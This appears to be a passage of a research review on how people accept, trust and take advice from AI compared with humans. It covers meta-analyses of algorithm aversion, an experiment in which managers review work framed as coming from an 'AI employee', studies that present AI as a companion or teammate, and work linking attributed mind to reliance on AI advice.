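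Robots drew the most negative responses, the opposite of what Qin and colleagues found. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, a meta-analysis of 943 effect sizes from studies of customers, also found more aversion to robots than to chatbots and algorithms. The mix of tasks may explain the disagreement, since driving a car and greeting hotel guests are very different jobs for a robot. The results on software are more relevant to advice from a chatbot.

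Aversion to AI has weakened. Zehnle and colleagues found that it was close to zero in the most recent studies, especially when participants judged competence or performance. Li and colleagues pooled results from 119,358 people and found an average d of −0.15 (−0.22 to −0.08). Acceptance rose by 0.02 with each later year of publication, and at that rate a d of −0.15 would reach zero in seven or eight years. Gelbrich and colleagues found a similar trend for chatbots and algorithms but not for robots.

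A pooled average therefore reflects the period when its studies were done, and it probably overstates current aversion to AI. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) still found that customers respond less favourably to AI on average, across 468 effect sizes, but a recent meta-analysis can consist largely of older experiments. The decline in aversion may also partly reflect changes in what researchers study. Li and colleagues adjusted for many such changes, but only in the features they had coded.

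Zehnle and colleagues also found smaller effects in more realistic experiments, so some of the aversion may come from asking people to imagine an AI they have never used. Li and colleagues found no difference between real and hypothetical settings, but they had only seven real-world effect sizes and could have missed a large difference.

### Features of a tool and features of an agent

Li and colleagues relate their results to whether people accept AI as a tool or as an agent. Coders recorded nine features of each AI, mostly as present or absent, rather than giving it a single score for how agent-like it was. The researchers then worked out what each view predicts about these features. They linked transparency and reliability to the tool view, and humanlike looks or language and the AI's role to the agent view. They linked capability, breadth of expertise, cost and human involvement to both.

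Of the nine features, capability had the largest effect, with acceptance 0.48 higher when participants perceived the AI as more capable than humans. This result doesn't distinguish between the two readings, because people want both instruments and advisers to be capable. The two readings lead to opposite predictions for three other features.

| Feature of the AI | Tool reading predicts | Agent reading predicts | Change in acceptance (d) |
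|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, not specialised | Higher, because one tool does more | Lower, because people want an expert | 0.28 |
| Costs money to use | Lower, because cost reduces its value | Higher, because a fee suggests competence | 0.37, but unstable |
| Needs more human involvement | Lower, because it saves less effort | Higher, because people keep control and interact | 0.05, may be chance |

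The preference for general-purpose AI favours the tool reading. The apparent preference for AI that costs money favours the agent reading, but that result comes from only eight effect sizes and depends largely on a few of them. The third feature favours neither reading.

Humanlike looks or language lowered acceptance by 0.38, although one might expect them to raise it if people readily treated AI as an agent. Li and colleagues point out that an imperfect imitation can also remind people that they are dealing with a machine. Acceptance was also 0.34 lower when the AI carried out decisions itself than when it only advised. The researchers had predicted this on the view that people treat AI as an agent and dislike handing control to another agent. But people may also dislike giving up control to something they see as a tool, such as a car without a steering wheel.

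The average combines AI that carried out decisions (153 of the 287 effect sizes) with AI that only advised (134), so it doesn't measure reactions to AI advice alone. Before adjustment for other features, acceptance was 0.17 lower when AI carried out decisions. A rough calculation from these figures gives an average d of about −0.23 for AI that acts and −0.06 for AI that advises. On that estimate, people were nearly neutral about AI advisers, and most of the reluctance concerned AI that decides for them.

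None of this evidence shows directly whether participants saw the AI as a tool or an agent. Li and colleagues inferred this from features of the systems, and they call for studies that measure it and test how it affects acceptance.

### Rating advice and acting on it

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate what an AI or a human has written, from decision-makers, who must accept or reject a recommendation. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, but less strongly when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance. Bystanders showed no significant preference, which does not prove that they valued the two equally.

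These results fit the idea that people want a human adviser when they will bear the consequences. But bystanders and decision-makers also judge different things. A bystander can judge the quality of the text, while a decision-maker has to guess whether the advice will work for her and may want someone to hold responsible if it doesn't. A study could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same plan and randomly choosing who has to follow it.

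The investors in Musso and Kappes's study had real money at stake in their decisions, yet they gave AI and human recommendations about equal weight. If the sums were small, the decisions may have felt remote. Alternatively, deciding how far to adjust a number may differ from deciding whether to accept a recommendation. An investor who distrusts the AI can still move a little towards its figure, but a patient usually has to take a treatment or refuse it.

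### What people say and what they do

Qin and colleagues found that people's appreciation of AI was stronger in their attitudes than in their behaviour. By contrast, investors in Musso and Kappes's study said they preferred a human to the AI but relied on the two about equally.

Other meta-analyses come closer to the investors' pattern. Gelbrich and colleagues found that customers intended to use automated agents less than human ones, with an effect equivalent to a d of about −0.44. The equivalent effect on behaviour towards the agent, such as choosing it, was about −0.04 and indistinguishable from zero. *How Do Machines Win and How Do Humans Matter?* (Jiang, 2025) pooled 170 studies of marketing and services and found that AI reliably improved behavioural outcomes, while its effects on attitudes were less robust.

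These findings can all be true, because meta-analyses mostly compare attitudes in one set of studies with behaviour in another. Suppose d is 0.3 for attitudes and 0.4 for behaviour in forecasting, and −0.6 and −0.5 in medicine. Behaviour is then slightly more favourable to AI than attitudes are on both tasks. But if four-fifths of the attitude studies concern forecasting and four-fifths of the behaviour studies concern medicine, the pooled averages are 0.12 for attitudes and −0.32 for behaviour, which makes attitudes look more favourable overall.

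In the data that Li and colleagues pooled, the average d was −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, a gap that may be due to chance. After they adjusted for 21 other study characteristics, acceptance was 0.27 lower for behaviour than for attitudes. Acceptance was also 0.36 higher when participants could earn extra rewards, for example for accuracy. Together, these two estimates imply that people paid for good decisions would be about 0.09 more favourable to AI in their behaviour than unpaid people are in their attitudes. The investors had money at stake only when they invested, so their pattern roughly fits Li and colleagues' model.

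Studies also compare AI with different human advisers, such as a doctor or a friend. People asked in a survey whether they prefer a human may picture someone they already trust, but the human in an experiment is often a stranger. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 effect sizes and found that only information suggesting how good the advice was independently predicted how much weight people gave it. If participants know equally little about a human stranger and an AI, they have little reason to weight their advice differently, whatever they think of human advisers in general.

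Attitude questions also differ from one another. In *Me vs. the machine?*, 283 people rated their preference on ten topics from 0 (AI advice) to 100 (human advice). The average was 62.87, and they favoured AI only for technology and software. The study reports a d of 0.74, far larger than the pooled averages, but this divides the distance between the average and the midpoint of 50 by the variation between people's averages over the ten topics. Dividing by the standard deviation reported with the average, 28.01, gives 0.46. Neither figure is directly comparable with the difference between a group that rated an AI and a group that rated a human.

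It may also matter whether people compare the two kinds of adviser directly, which the investors did only when they stated a preference. Qin and colleagues found less appreciation of AI when the same people judged both, which could make stated preferences look more averse to AI than behaviour does. This explanation is uncertain because Li and colleagues found no such effect of study design. An experiment could test it by asking some participants to choose between the two advisers and others to rate just one, then measuring how far each group follows the advice.

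## Describing the AI as a tool, a colleague or a companion

Li and colleagues used the features of AI systems to infer whether people accept them as tools or as agents. Researchers can test this more directly by keeping the AI's output the same and changing only how they describe its role.

Even if a role description changes behaviour, people have not necessarily begun to treat the AI as an agent. They may have inferred from the description how good the AI is. A manager, for example, may assume that her firm would not assign her a bad employee, human or artificial. She might then check an "AI employee's" work less because she expects fewer errors, just as she would with a better calculator.

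### AI employees on the organisation chart

Some companies now give AI agents (programs that can carry out tasks by themselves) a job title and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Twenty-three percent said that their organisation listed AI agents on such charts, and 31 percent said that its leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports that one manager's organisation has an agent named Kevin, and that people there respond to errors by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

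About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to find planted errors in five documents, which were job descriptions for those in human resources and budgets for those in finance. One randomly chosen group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another read that the documents were drafted by ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third read that they were drafted by Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

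The researchers scored each review with a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are errors) with recall (the share of errors that the manager caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 items, 7 of which are errors. Her precision is 0.70, her recall is 0.35 and her F1 is about 0.47. Flagging everything gives perfect recall but poor precision, so F1 rewards careful checking more than indiscriminate flagging.

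Managers also said whether they wanted someone else to review the documents. Nearly all did, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

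Across all managers, the AI-employee description had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Results differed in organisations that already listed AI agents on their org charts. The table shows how much results under the AI-employee description differed from those under the AI-tool description, with every outcome on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | All managers | No AI on the chart | AI on the chart |
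|---|---|---|---|
| Review score (F1) | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Requested further review, at a possible cost | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
| Accountability given to oneself | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Accountability given to the AI | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

Where AI was on the chart, the average review score fell by 6.9 points, or about 16 percent, from 44 under the tool description. The share of managers requesting further review rose from 50 to 72 percent, a relative increase of 44 percent. Managers' share of accountability fell from 51 to 42 points, and the AI's share rose from 19 to 27.

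Several summaries leave out the condition under which these numbers hold. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), published by BCG, the consulting firm that employs three of the researchers, states that managers identified 18 percent fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee. It cites a study of more than 1,200 managers but doesn't mention organisation charts. ISPR's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026) repeats the figure and also omits the condition. The word "employee" made no detectable difference for most of the managers tested, but a reader of these summaries would conclude that it makes managers in general careless.

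F1 is not a count of errors caught. The share of errors caught fell from about 37 to 30 percent in the subgroup, a drop of 19 percent. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a July 2026 version of the paper, which gives about 16 percent for the same subgroup, but the gap between 16 and 18 percent matters much less.

### How far to trust the subgroup

Wiles and colleagues had a reason to expect this pattern. They argue that "AI employee" is an empty phrase to most managers, but means something real to those whose firms have given AI a formal position. They asked about organisation charts before the experiment, so the way the AI was described in it can't have influenced those answers.

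The subgroup is small, however, so the estimates are imprecise. If 23 percent of the 813 managers came from organisations with AI on the chart, there were about 190 of them, or a little over 60 for each description. The effect on the review score was 8.4 points worse in these organisations than in the others, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 1 to 16 points. The difference was clearer for requests for review, at 25 points (8 to 42). The shift of blame to the AI is the least certain finding, because the interval includes zero for both accountability measures.

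Wiles and colleagues divided the managers in four ways (by organisation charts, daily AI use, industry and firm size) and compared four outcomes each time. Making more comparisons raises the odds of finding an effect by chance. With 16 independent comparisons, chance alone would produce a result as strong as the one for requests for review about 6 percent of the time. That standard is probably too harsh, because the researchers used the last three divisions to check whether something other than organisation charts explained the pattern. None of the three reproduced it.

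The researchers registered the experiment, but the public entry (Bedard, 2026, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*) mentions neither the organisation-chart subgroup nor accountability. It refers to a fuller analysis plan that may mention both, but that plan is not public, so readers cannot use it to check whether the researchers chose the subgroup in advance.

Even if the subgroup effect is real, organisation charts may not be its cause. Firms choose whether to list AI agents, and those that do are larger on average, with managers who use AI more and hold less senior positions. A manager in such a firm may also have worked with AI agents that made few mistakes, and have learned to review their work less. The check on daily AI use does not rule this out, because someone can use a chatbot every day without supervising an agent.

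The descriptions also differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. The AI employee, ALEX-3, had supposedly been on the team for six months and had done the drafting. Six months suggests a track record, and people normally check their own drafts differently from a subordinate's. The same two details applied to the human Alex, but managers in the subgroup did not review his work less accurately than the tool's. So neither detail can explain the decline by itself, though either may matter more when the employee is an AI.

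### What the managers may have been thinking

In HCAMag's account, Wiles compares the effect to naming a spreadsheet. People blame themselves for an error they make in a spreadsheet, she says, but if they call the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to think Steve made the error. Her co-author Matthew Kropp told Fortune (2026) that employees felt able to shift accountability to the technology, although software cannot be held accountable. On this view, the managers checked less and asked for another reviewer because they no longer saw checking as their job.

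The requests for review may have been sensible, because a manager who had caught fewer than half of the errors gained tickets by asking for help. Most managers had caught fewer than half, and those in the subgroup caught even fewer under the AI-employee description. Wiles and colleagues checked how often managers' decisions about asking for a review matched their performance. In the subgroup, the AI-employee description raised that rate by about 17 percentage points. These managers may have asked for help because they knew they had reviewed the work badly.

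The results only partly fit the agent reading. Some responsibility moved to the AI, as that reading predicts. But if managers had treated ALEX-3 like a human subordinate, they should have reviewed its work about as well as Alex's, and in the subgroup they reviewed it worse. Wiles and colleagues conclude that an AI employee is a new category, neither tool nor human worker. This is plausible, but they infer it from managers' behavior. They asked managers to identify who had drafted the documents, but did not ask them whether ALEX-3 had intentions or could deserve blame.

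In this study, calling AI a colleague had no detectable effect on managers' wish to adopt AI tools or their excitement about them, though companies often hope it will make staff more willing to use AI. This may be because about 90 percent of the managers were already keen. The description did raise the share who would be comfortable managing an AI employee, from 58 to 69 percent.

### Machines, tools and companions

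The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining and predicting what a complex system does. Someone who takes the physical stance towards a chess computer works out its next move from the electrical state of its circuits. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the circuits and assumes that the program will do what its designers built it to do. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the computer as having beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will protect its queen because it wants to win, without needing to suppose that it feels anything. Seeing an AI as a tool fits the physical and design stances, while seeing it as an agent fits the intentional stance.

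Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, made three videos about language models. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and explained what they are useful for, and the third presented them as companions with agency and intentions. All three videos lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. A fourth group of participants watched no video.

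In the first experiment, in November 2024, 470 US adults with no special knowledge of AI rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings of bodily capacities such as feeling tired stayed close to 1 in every group. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so participants were not merely repeating what they had heard.

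Believing that an AI has more of a mind was not associated with trusting it more. Participants rated their trust in the output of language models at 4.31 out of 7 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video. Perhaps people want a source of facts to be a tool, and find talk of friendship irrelevant or even suspicious.

The second experiment, with 604 people in August 2025, measured reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were correct, and the other half contradicted themselves. For example, one said that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that the authorities have banned diving there. The researchers prepared all the responses in advance so that every group saw the same kinds of answer equally often.

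Participants chose Theta's answer 76 percent of the time without a video, 75 percent after the machine video, 74 percent after the tool video and 77 percent after the companion video. These differences could easily be due to chance. The companion video again raised mind attribution, so people can see more of a mind in an AI without following its advice more often, at least on factual questions.

The videos did affect how people responded to contradictions. Across all groups, participants agreed with 85 percent of Theta's consistent answers and 62 percent of its inconsistent ones. Among those who watched the machine video, the figures were 87 and 57 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a language model as a machine may keep people vigilant. People who have just learned that the system generates text from patterns in data may more readily treat a contradiction as a malfunction,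 while those who think of it as a companion may assume it meant something sensible.

This vigilance would not have made participants more accurate. Half of Theta's inconsistent answers were correct, so participants who rejected more of them would have rejected correct answers about as often as incorrect ones. Outside the experiment, contradictions may be a better sign of error. Participants were also poor at detecting errors when no contradiction alerted them. They agreed with Theta's incorrect answers at least as often as with its correct ones, probably because the researchers chose topics few people know about.

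The measure of reliance is fairly crude, because participants gave no initial answer and someone guessing at random would have agreed with Theta half the time. Each group's average also has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the companion video. The questions were also impersonal. People who see an AI as a companion might follow its advice more on a personal question, such as whether to leave a job, because they may want an adviser who seems to care about them.

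Using the AI weakened some of the effect on beliefs. Participants who had watched the companion video rated Theta's cognitive capacities at 5.41 on average if they gave their ratings after answering the questions, and 5.83 if they gave them before. The tool group showed a similar drop. Theta contradicted itself far more often than current chatbots do, so using a better system might have lowered the ratings less, or raised them.

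### Calling the AI a teammate

"Teammate" suggests more equality than "employee" and less intimacy than "companion". *What's in a Name?* (*Human Factors*, 2026) reports three studies of the term. The first surveyed 751 US employees who used AI at work at least once a week. Those who regarded their AI as a teammate attributed more agency (planning and pursuing goals) and conscious experience (having feelings) to it. The survey can't show whether regarding the AI as a teammate came before or after these beliefs.

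In the other two studies, students imagined a newcomer joining their team. The second study, with 485 participants, described the newcomer, either a human or an AI, as a "teammate" or as "support". Participants rated the AI's agency at 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called support, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The wording made no difference for human newcomers, presumably because people already assume that a person can plan.

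The third study, with 505 students, compared an AI "teammate" with an AI "tool" and found clearer effects. Students attributed more agency and conscious experience to the teammate. Those who attributed more agency also found the AI more useful and easier to interact with, and were more inclined to interact with it. But among students who attributed the same amount of mind to the AI, those given a "teammate" rated it lower on all three measures. For the intention to interact with the AI, the estimated gain through perceived agency (0.13) offset less than half of the word's remaining negative effect (−0.35).

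The researchers suggest that "teammate" may raise acceptance by implying a mind and lower it in other ways, such as by making people fear for their jobs. Their calculation rests on a doubtful assumption, because they randomly assigned the word but not the students' beliefs about the AI's mind. A student who likes AI may rate both its mind and its usefulness highly. That would exaggerate how much the word raises acceptance by implying a mind, and make its remaining effect look more negative than it is. Comparing the two groups directly avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no reliable difference for two of the three outcomes.

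These students never worked with the AI or received advice from it, so the studies measure intentions and trust, not reliance. As in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a more social description led people to attribute more of a mind to the AI. Neither set of experiments showed that such a description makes people clearly more willing to use or follow the AI.

### Roles defined by what the AI does

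An AI's role can also mean what it contributes to a decision. A recommender names the option it calculates is best, while an analyser sets out the evidence for each option and leaves the choice to the user. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared these two roles and a third, a devil's advocate that argues against the user's view. When the AI was less accurate, the analyser could be more effective than the recommender. A plausible reason is that users who have to weigh the evidence themselves have a chance to notice when it is weak. The AI systems in the study are old by now, but this reasoning still applies wherever an AI often makes mistakes.

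Wiesenfeld and Nov (2026) found that people wanted options from an AI, but options plus a recommendation from a human expert. People who treat AI as a tool might well have this preference, because a list of options leaves the decision to them, while following a recommendation means accepting someone else's judgment. They might equally have it because they think AI is good at finding options but bad at judging them. The preference also fits Li and colleagues' finding that people accept AI less when it carries out decisions than when it only advises.

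Comparisons of functions do not isolate the effect of the role description, because an analyser and a recommender give the user different texts. But these comparisons may matter more in practice. Chen and colleagues' participants had learned to see the AI as a machine, yet they still usually chose the answer it recommended.

### Taking responsibility alongside an AI

Wiles and colleagues found that some managers shifted accountability to an AI employee. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that people took more responsibility when they worked with an AI than with a person.

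In their four experiments, a total of 1,801 participants read about a team of two people, or of one person and an AI, that processed bank loans. Auditors found that the team had made a serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but not which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100. When they imagined themselves on the team, they took 7 to 10 points more responsibility if their partner was an AI rather than a human. In one of these experiments, the average was 58.9 with an AI partner and 48.5 with a human one. When they judged someone else, they also gave that person more responsibility if the partner was an AI, by about 12 points in one experiment and 9 in another.

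The researchers attribute this to perceived autonomy, or how free each member seems to act independently. In the one experiment that measured perceived autonomy, participants saw the AI as less autonomous than a human partner, and this accounted for a little under half of the 12-point difference. However, they judged autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted those judgments to justify the blame they had already given. In another experiment, participants attributed less of a mind to the AI than to a human colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility.

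The two sets of findings could both be true, though they seem to conflict, because they rest on different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human partner, whereas the shift that Wiles and colleagues emphasise is between an AI employee and an AI tool. Someone could take the most responsibility for a tool's work, less for an AI colleague's and the least for a human colleague's.

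In Wiles and colleagues' data, managers in organisations without AI on the chart took about 4 points more accountability for the AI employee's documents than for the human employee's. Nyilasy and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, although the 4-point difference may be due to chance. In organisations with AI on the chart, managers took about 6 points less accountability for the AI employee's documents than for the human employee's. Any real conflict between the two studies is therefore limited to this smaller group of organisations, where the evidence on accountability is weakest.

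Perceived autonomy could explain why those organisations differ. A formal position and a list of duties imply to staff that an AI acts with some independence. Nyilasy and colleagues think their effect might reverse if people believed an AI had broad authority of its own. Nobody has tested this, and Wiles and colleagues did not ask managers how autonomous they thought ALEX-3 was. Researchers could test it by describing the same AI employee to everyone, telling a random half that it may approve payments alone, and asking who is accountable for an error.

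The two studies also asked about responsibility in different circumstances. The managers had just reviewed real documents, and nobody had told them about any harm. They could also assign points to their team or the organisation's leaders. The people imagining a bank loan knew that applicants had suffered, and could shift blame only to their partner. Many may have taken the blame themselves because they found it absurd to hold a program responsible for discrimination and had no one else to blame. Adding the software's maker or the bank's management to the slider would show how much of the extra responsibility people accept as their own.

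## Beliefs about AI minds and the weight given to its advice

If people treat an AI as an agent, those who attribute more of a mind to it might follow its advice more. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this when a video presented language models as companions, but the video raised mind attribution by only about half a point out of 7, and people's own beliefs about AI differ by far more. Other researchers have compared people who already hold different beliefs, or have made the AI itself seem more or less human.

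### Politeness towards computers

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know that a computer is not a person. This became known as the Computers Are Social Actors (CASA) theory. If it is right, someone could defer to an AI out of politeness while sincerely denying that it thinks or feels anything.

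Reeves and Nass (1996) note that people asked for their opinion of a book will be kinder about it if the author is asking than if a stranger is. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people treat a desktop computer the same way. Students read 20 facts about American culture on the screen and took a test. The computer then told them how they had done and praised its own teaching. The students rated its performance on 21 adjectives such as "helpful" and "fair", some on the same computer and others on an identical one in another room. The average score was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, as if the students had not wanted to criticise the machine directly.

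That comparison had about ten students per group. The effect size (d) was roughly 1.5, which is very large for a social experiment, and effects that large in such small samples often shrink when the experiment is repeated.

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) came closer to studying advice in *Can computers be teammates?*. They had 56 students rank 12 items, such as a mirror and a bottle of water, by their importance for surviving in a desert. The students then exchanged information about each item with a computer that had ranked the items differently, and ranked them again. Telling some students that they and the computer formed the "blue team" had no detectable effect. But students who were told they would receive the same evaluation as the computer moved their rankings closer to the computer's than the others did (d ≈ 0.9), and thought its information was better.

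Nass and colleagues concluded that people can treat a computer as a teammate. But a student who will be evaluated together with the computer has a practical reason to make their rankings agree, whatever she thinks the computer is. The experiment also had no human partner for comparison.

Researchers who compared how people talk to a computer and to a person soon found differences. Shechtman and Horowitz gave all participants the same scripted replies, but told some that the replies came from a program and others that they came from a person next door. They presented their results as a challenge to the view that the two kinds of conversation are alike. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to engage and appease an interviewer they believed to be human than one they believed to be a computer.

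Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants in the Netherlands, following the original script. The average score was 5.7 on both computers, and the sample was large enough to rule out a politeness effect larger than a d of about 0.3. Heyselaar's explanation is that hardly anyone in the early 1990s had encountered a computer that behaved socially, while people who have grown up with such machines no longer respond to them socially. If so, chatbots may also lose their social influence as they become familiar.

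The scores leave some doubt about whether politeness had faded, because ratings on the same computer stayed where they were and ratings on the other computer rose. If politeness had faded, one might expect ratings on the same computer to fall towards the franker figure. Heyselaar mentions that participants may have assumed the two computers shared their data, and so been polite to both. Another possibility is that these participants liked the tutorial more, since the two studies took place in different countries almost 30 years apart.

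Age may also matter. Heyselaar's participants were about 23 on average, and a later study, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found a social response to computers among people aged 43 to 51 but not among adults under 30. That fits the idea that familiarity weakens the response. But novelty alone is not enough to produce it, since Leichtmann and Nitsch found no politeness effect with robots in 2020, although few people are used to robots.

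### Attributed intelligence, experience and consciousness

Politeness is at most an indirect sign of what people believe about a machine. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked people about those beliefs directly, then measured whether they took the machine's advice. The participants, 410 US adults, answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the same quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its quality.

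Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and its capacity for each of 20 mental states. Ten of the states concerned intelligence (such as planning, remembering and knowing) and ten experience (such as fear, guilt and happiness). About half the participants gave the ratings before the quiz and the rest afterwards.

The adviser disagreed with participants on 39 percent of the questions, and on those they switched to its answer 58 percent of the time. Switching did not make them more accurate, because they and the adviser were each right 62 percent of the time. When two equally accurate judges disagree on a question with two answers, each is right about half the time, so switching neither helps nor hurts. Participants could not have known that the adviser was only as accurate as they were, and someone who believed the advice came from ChatGPT might reasonably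 have switched more often, since language models tend to get population figures right.

Most participants thought ChatGPT fairly intelligent (59 out of 100 on average) but almost without feelings (12 out of 100). Forty-three percent gave it the lowest possible rating for consciousness, and the median rating was 6.

Those who rated its consciousness higher did not follow it more. The correlation between the two was −0.10, which means that consciousness ratings accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in switching. To judge how strong this evidence is, Colombatto and colleagues used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another:

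Bayes factor = P(data | hypothesis A) / P(data | hypothesis B)

A value of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if A is true as if B is true, 0.1 means the reverse, and a value near 1 means that the data barely favor either. The researchers treated values above 3 or below 0.3 as conclusive.

The Bayes factor comparing a positive correlation with no correlation was 0.02, meaning the data were about 50 times as likely if consciousness ratings had no relation to advice-taking as they were if the relation was positive. When the comparison allowed a correlation in either direction, the Bayes factor was 0.47, which is inconclusive. So we can be fairly confident that people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were not more inclined to follow its advice on this task, but we can't tell whether they were slightly less inclined or no different.

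A Bayes factor also depends on what each hypothesis assumes in advance. Here, the positive hypothesis treated every correlation from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, so it did badly partly because it gave so much weight to large correlations that the data clearly didn't show. But the ordinary 95 percent interval, which runs from −0.20 to just below zero, is also evidence against a positive correlation.

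The ratings of the 20 mental states explain part of this result. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT followed its advice more. Among those who saw almost no feeling in it, people who rated its intelligence 10 points higher switched about 3 percentage points more often. People who attributed more experience to it followed its advice less than others who thought it equally intelligent. Consciousness ratings rose with both attributed intelligence and attributed experience, so the two tendencies may largely have cancelled out.

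People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious did tend to say they trusted its advice more in general. The correlation was 0.25, with a Bayes factor of more than 40,000 in favour of a link. For stated trust on the quiz, the correlation was only 0.11 and the Bayes factor was inconclusive. A researcher who had relied on the general question alone would have concluded that seeing a mind in ChatGPT makes people depend on it. People may answer the general question partly by how warmly they feel about the system, and think harder about its competence when they have to make a specific choice in the quiz, such as between Colombia and Germany.

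### How far the correlations can be pushed

Colombatto and colleagues did not assign anyone a belief about ChatGPT, so enthusiasm for AI may lead people both to rate its intelligence highly and to follow its advice readily. There is little sign that taking the advice changed the intelligence ratings, which were about the same whether people gave them before or after the quiz and did not depend on how accurate the advice had been.

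Careless answers might explain some of the negative link between attributing experience to ChatGPT and switching answers after its advice. Most people rated ChatGPT's capacity for feelings such as guilt or passion near the bottom of the scale, so anyone clicking at random would seem to attribute a great deal of experience to it. They would also switch about half the time, slightly less often than the average participant. The researchers excluded 82 people who too often could not report which answer ChatGPT had just given, which should have removed the worst cases.

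The researchers suggest that the negative link, if real, may arise because people expect an emotional AI to be volatile or biased, and so less reliable on factual questions. People who often used social AI such as Replika, a companion chatbot, attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and took less of its advice, while frequent users of digital assistants such as Siri took more of it. Perhaps using companion apps leads people to see AI as company rather than as a source of information, though the two groups may have differed before they used either product.

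An adviser's feelings are irrelevant to population figures, and Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that the result could be different for advice about relationships or mental health.

### Voice, pronouns and warmth

Randomly assigning people to different versions of an AI keeps their existing enthusiasm for AI from skewing the comparison. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 US adults ask a simulated language model 20 set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Its answers began either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard them in a synthetic voice.

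The word "I" did not make the system seem more human. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. The researchers suggest that "I" may sound like an expert speaking when the topic is medication, but like mere opinion when it is careers. They also say people may have stopped noticing the opening phrase because it never changed.

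The voice had a broader effect, making the system seem slightly more human, by less than one point out of 25, and its answers seem more accurate overall. But neither the voice nor the pronoun changed how trustworthy people found the system as a whole, or had a general effect on whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere. People who thought the system more humanlike also rated it more trustworthy, but the human-likeness score included a rating of competence, so some of that correlation is just a link between competence and trust.

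Saying "I" has little effect on how humanlike a chatbot seems, and its behaviour over several exchanges probably matters more. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) compared chatbots that showed many humanlike behaviours in conversation with chatbots that showed few. Among 1,101 people, the first kind scored 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25.

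Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, analysed the same cues by age in 1,530 adults. Generation Z, here people aged 18 to 26, rated the system as less humanlike, less trustworthy and less accurate than older generations did. But the voice raised ratings of human-likeness and accuracy in every generation. Young people may start with a lower opinion of AI yet be just as sensitive to its voice, which does not fit well with the idea that familiarity has simply stopped them from responding to it socially.

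In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's apparent ability and its apparent feelings separately. They instructed a Gemini model to show minimal, medium or maximal amounts of two qualities at a time. The qualities were warmth and competence for 58 participants, and cognitive empathy (understanding what the user feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share it) for another 57. Each participant rated the chatbot on seven-point scales in all nine combinations. The table shows how much ratings rose between the minimal and maximal levels.

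| Quality of the chatbot | Rise in human-likeness | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | No reliable change | 2.3 |
| Warmth | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Affective empathy | 0.5 | No reliable change |

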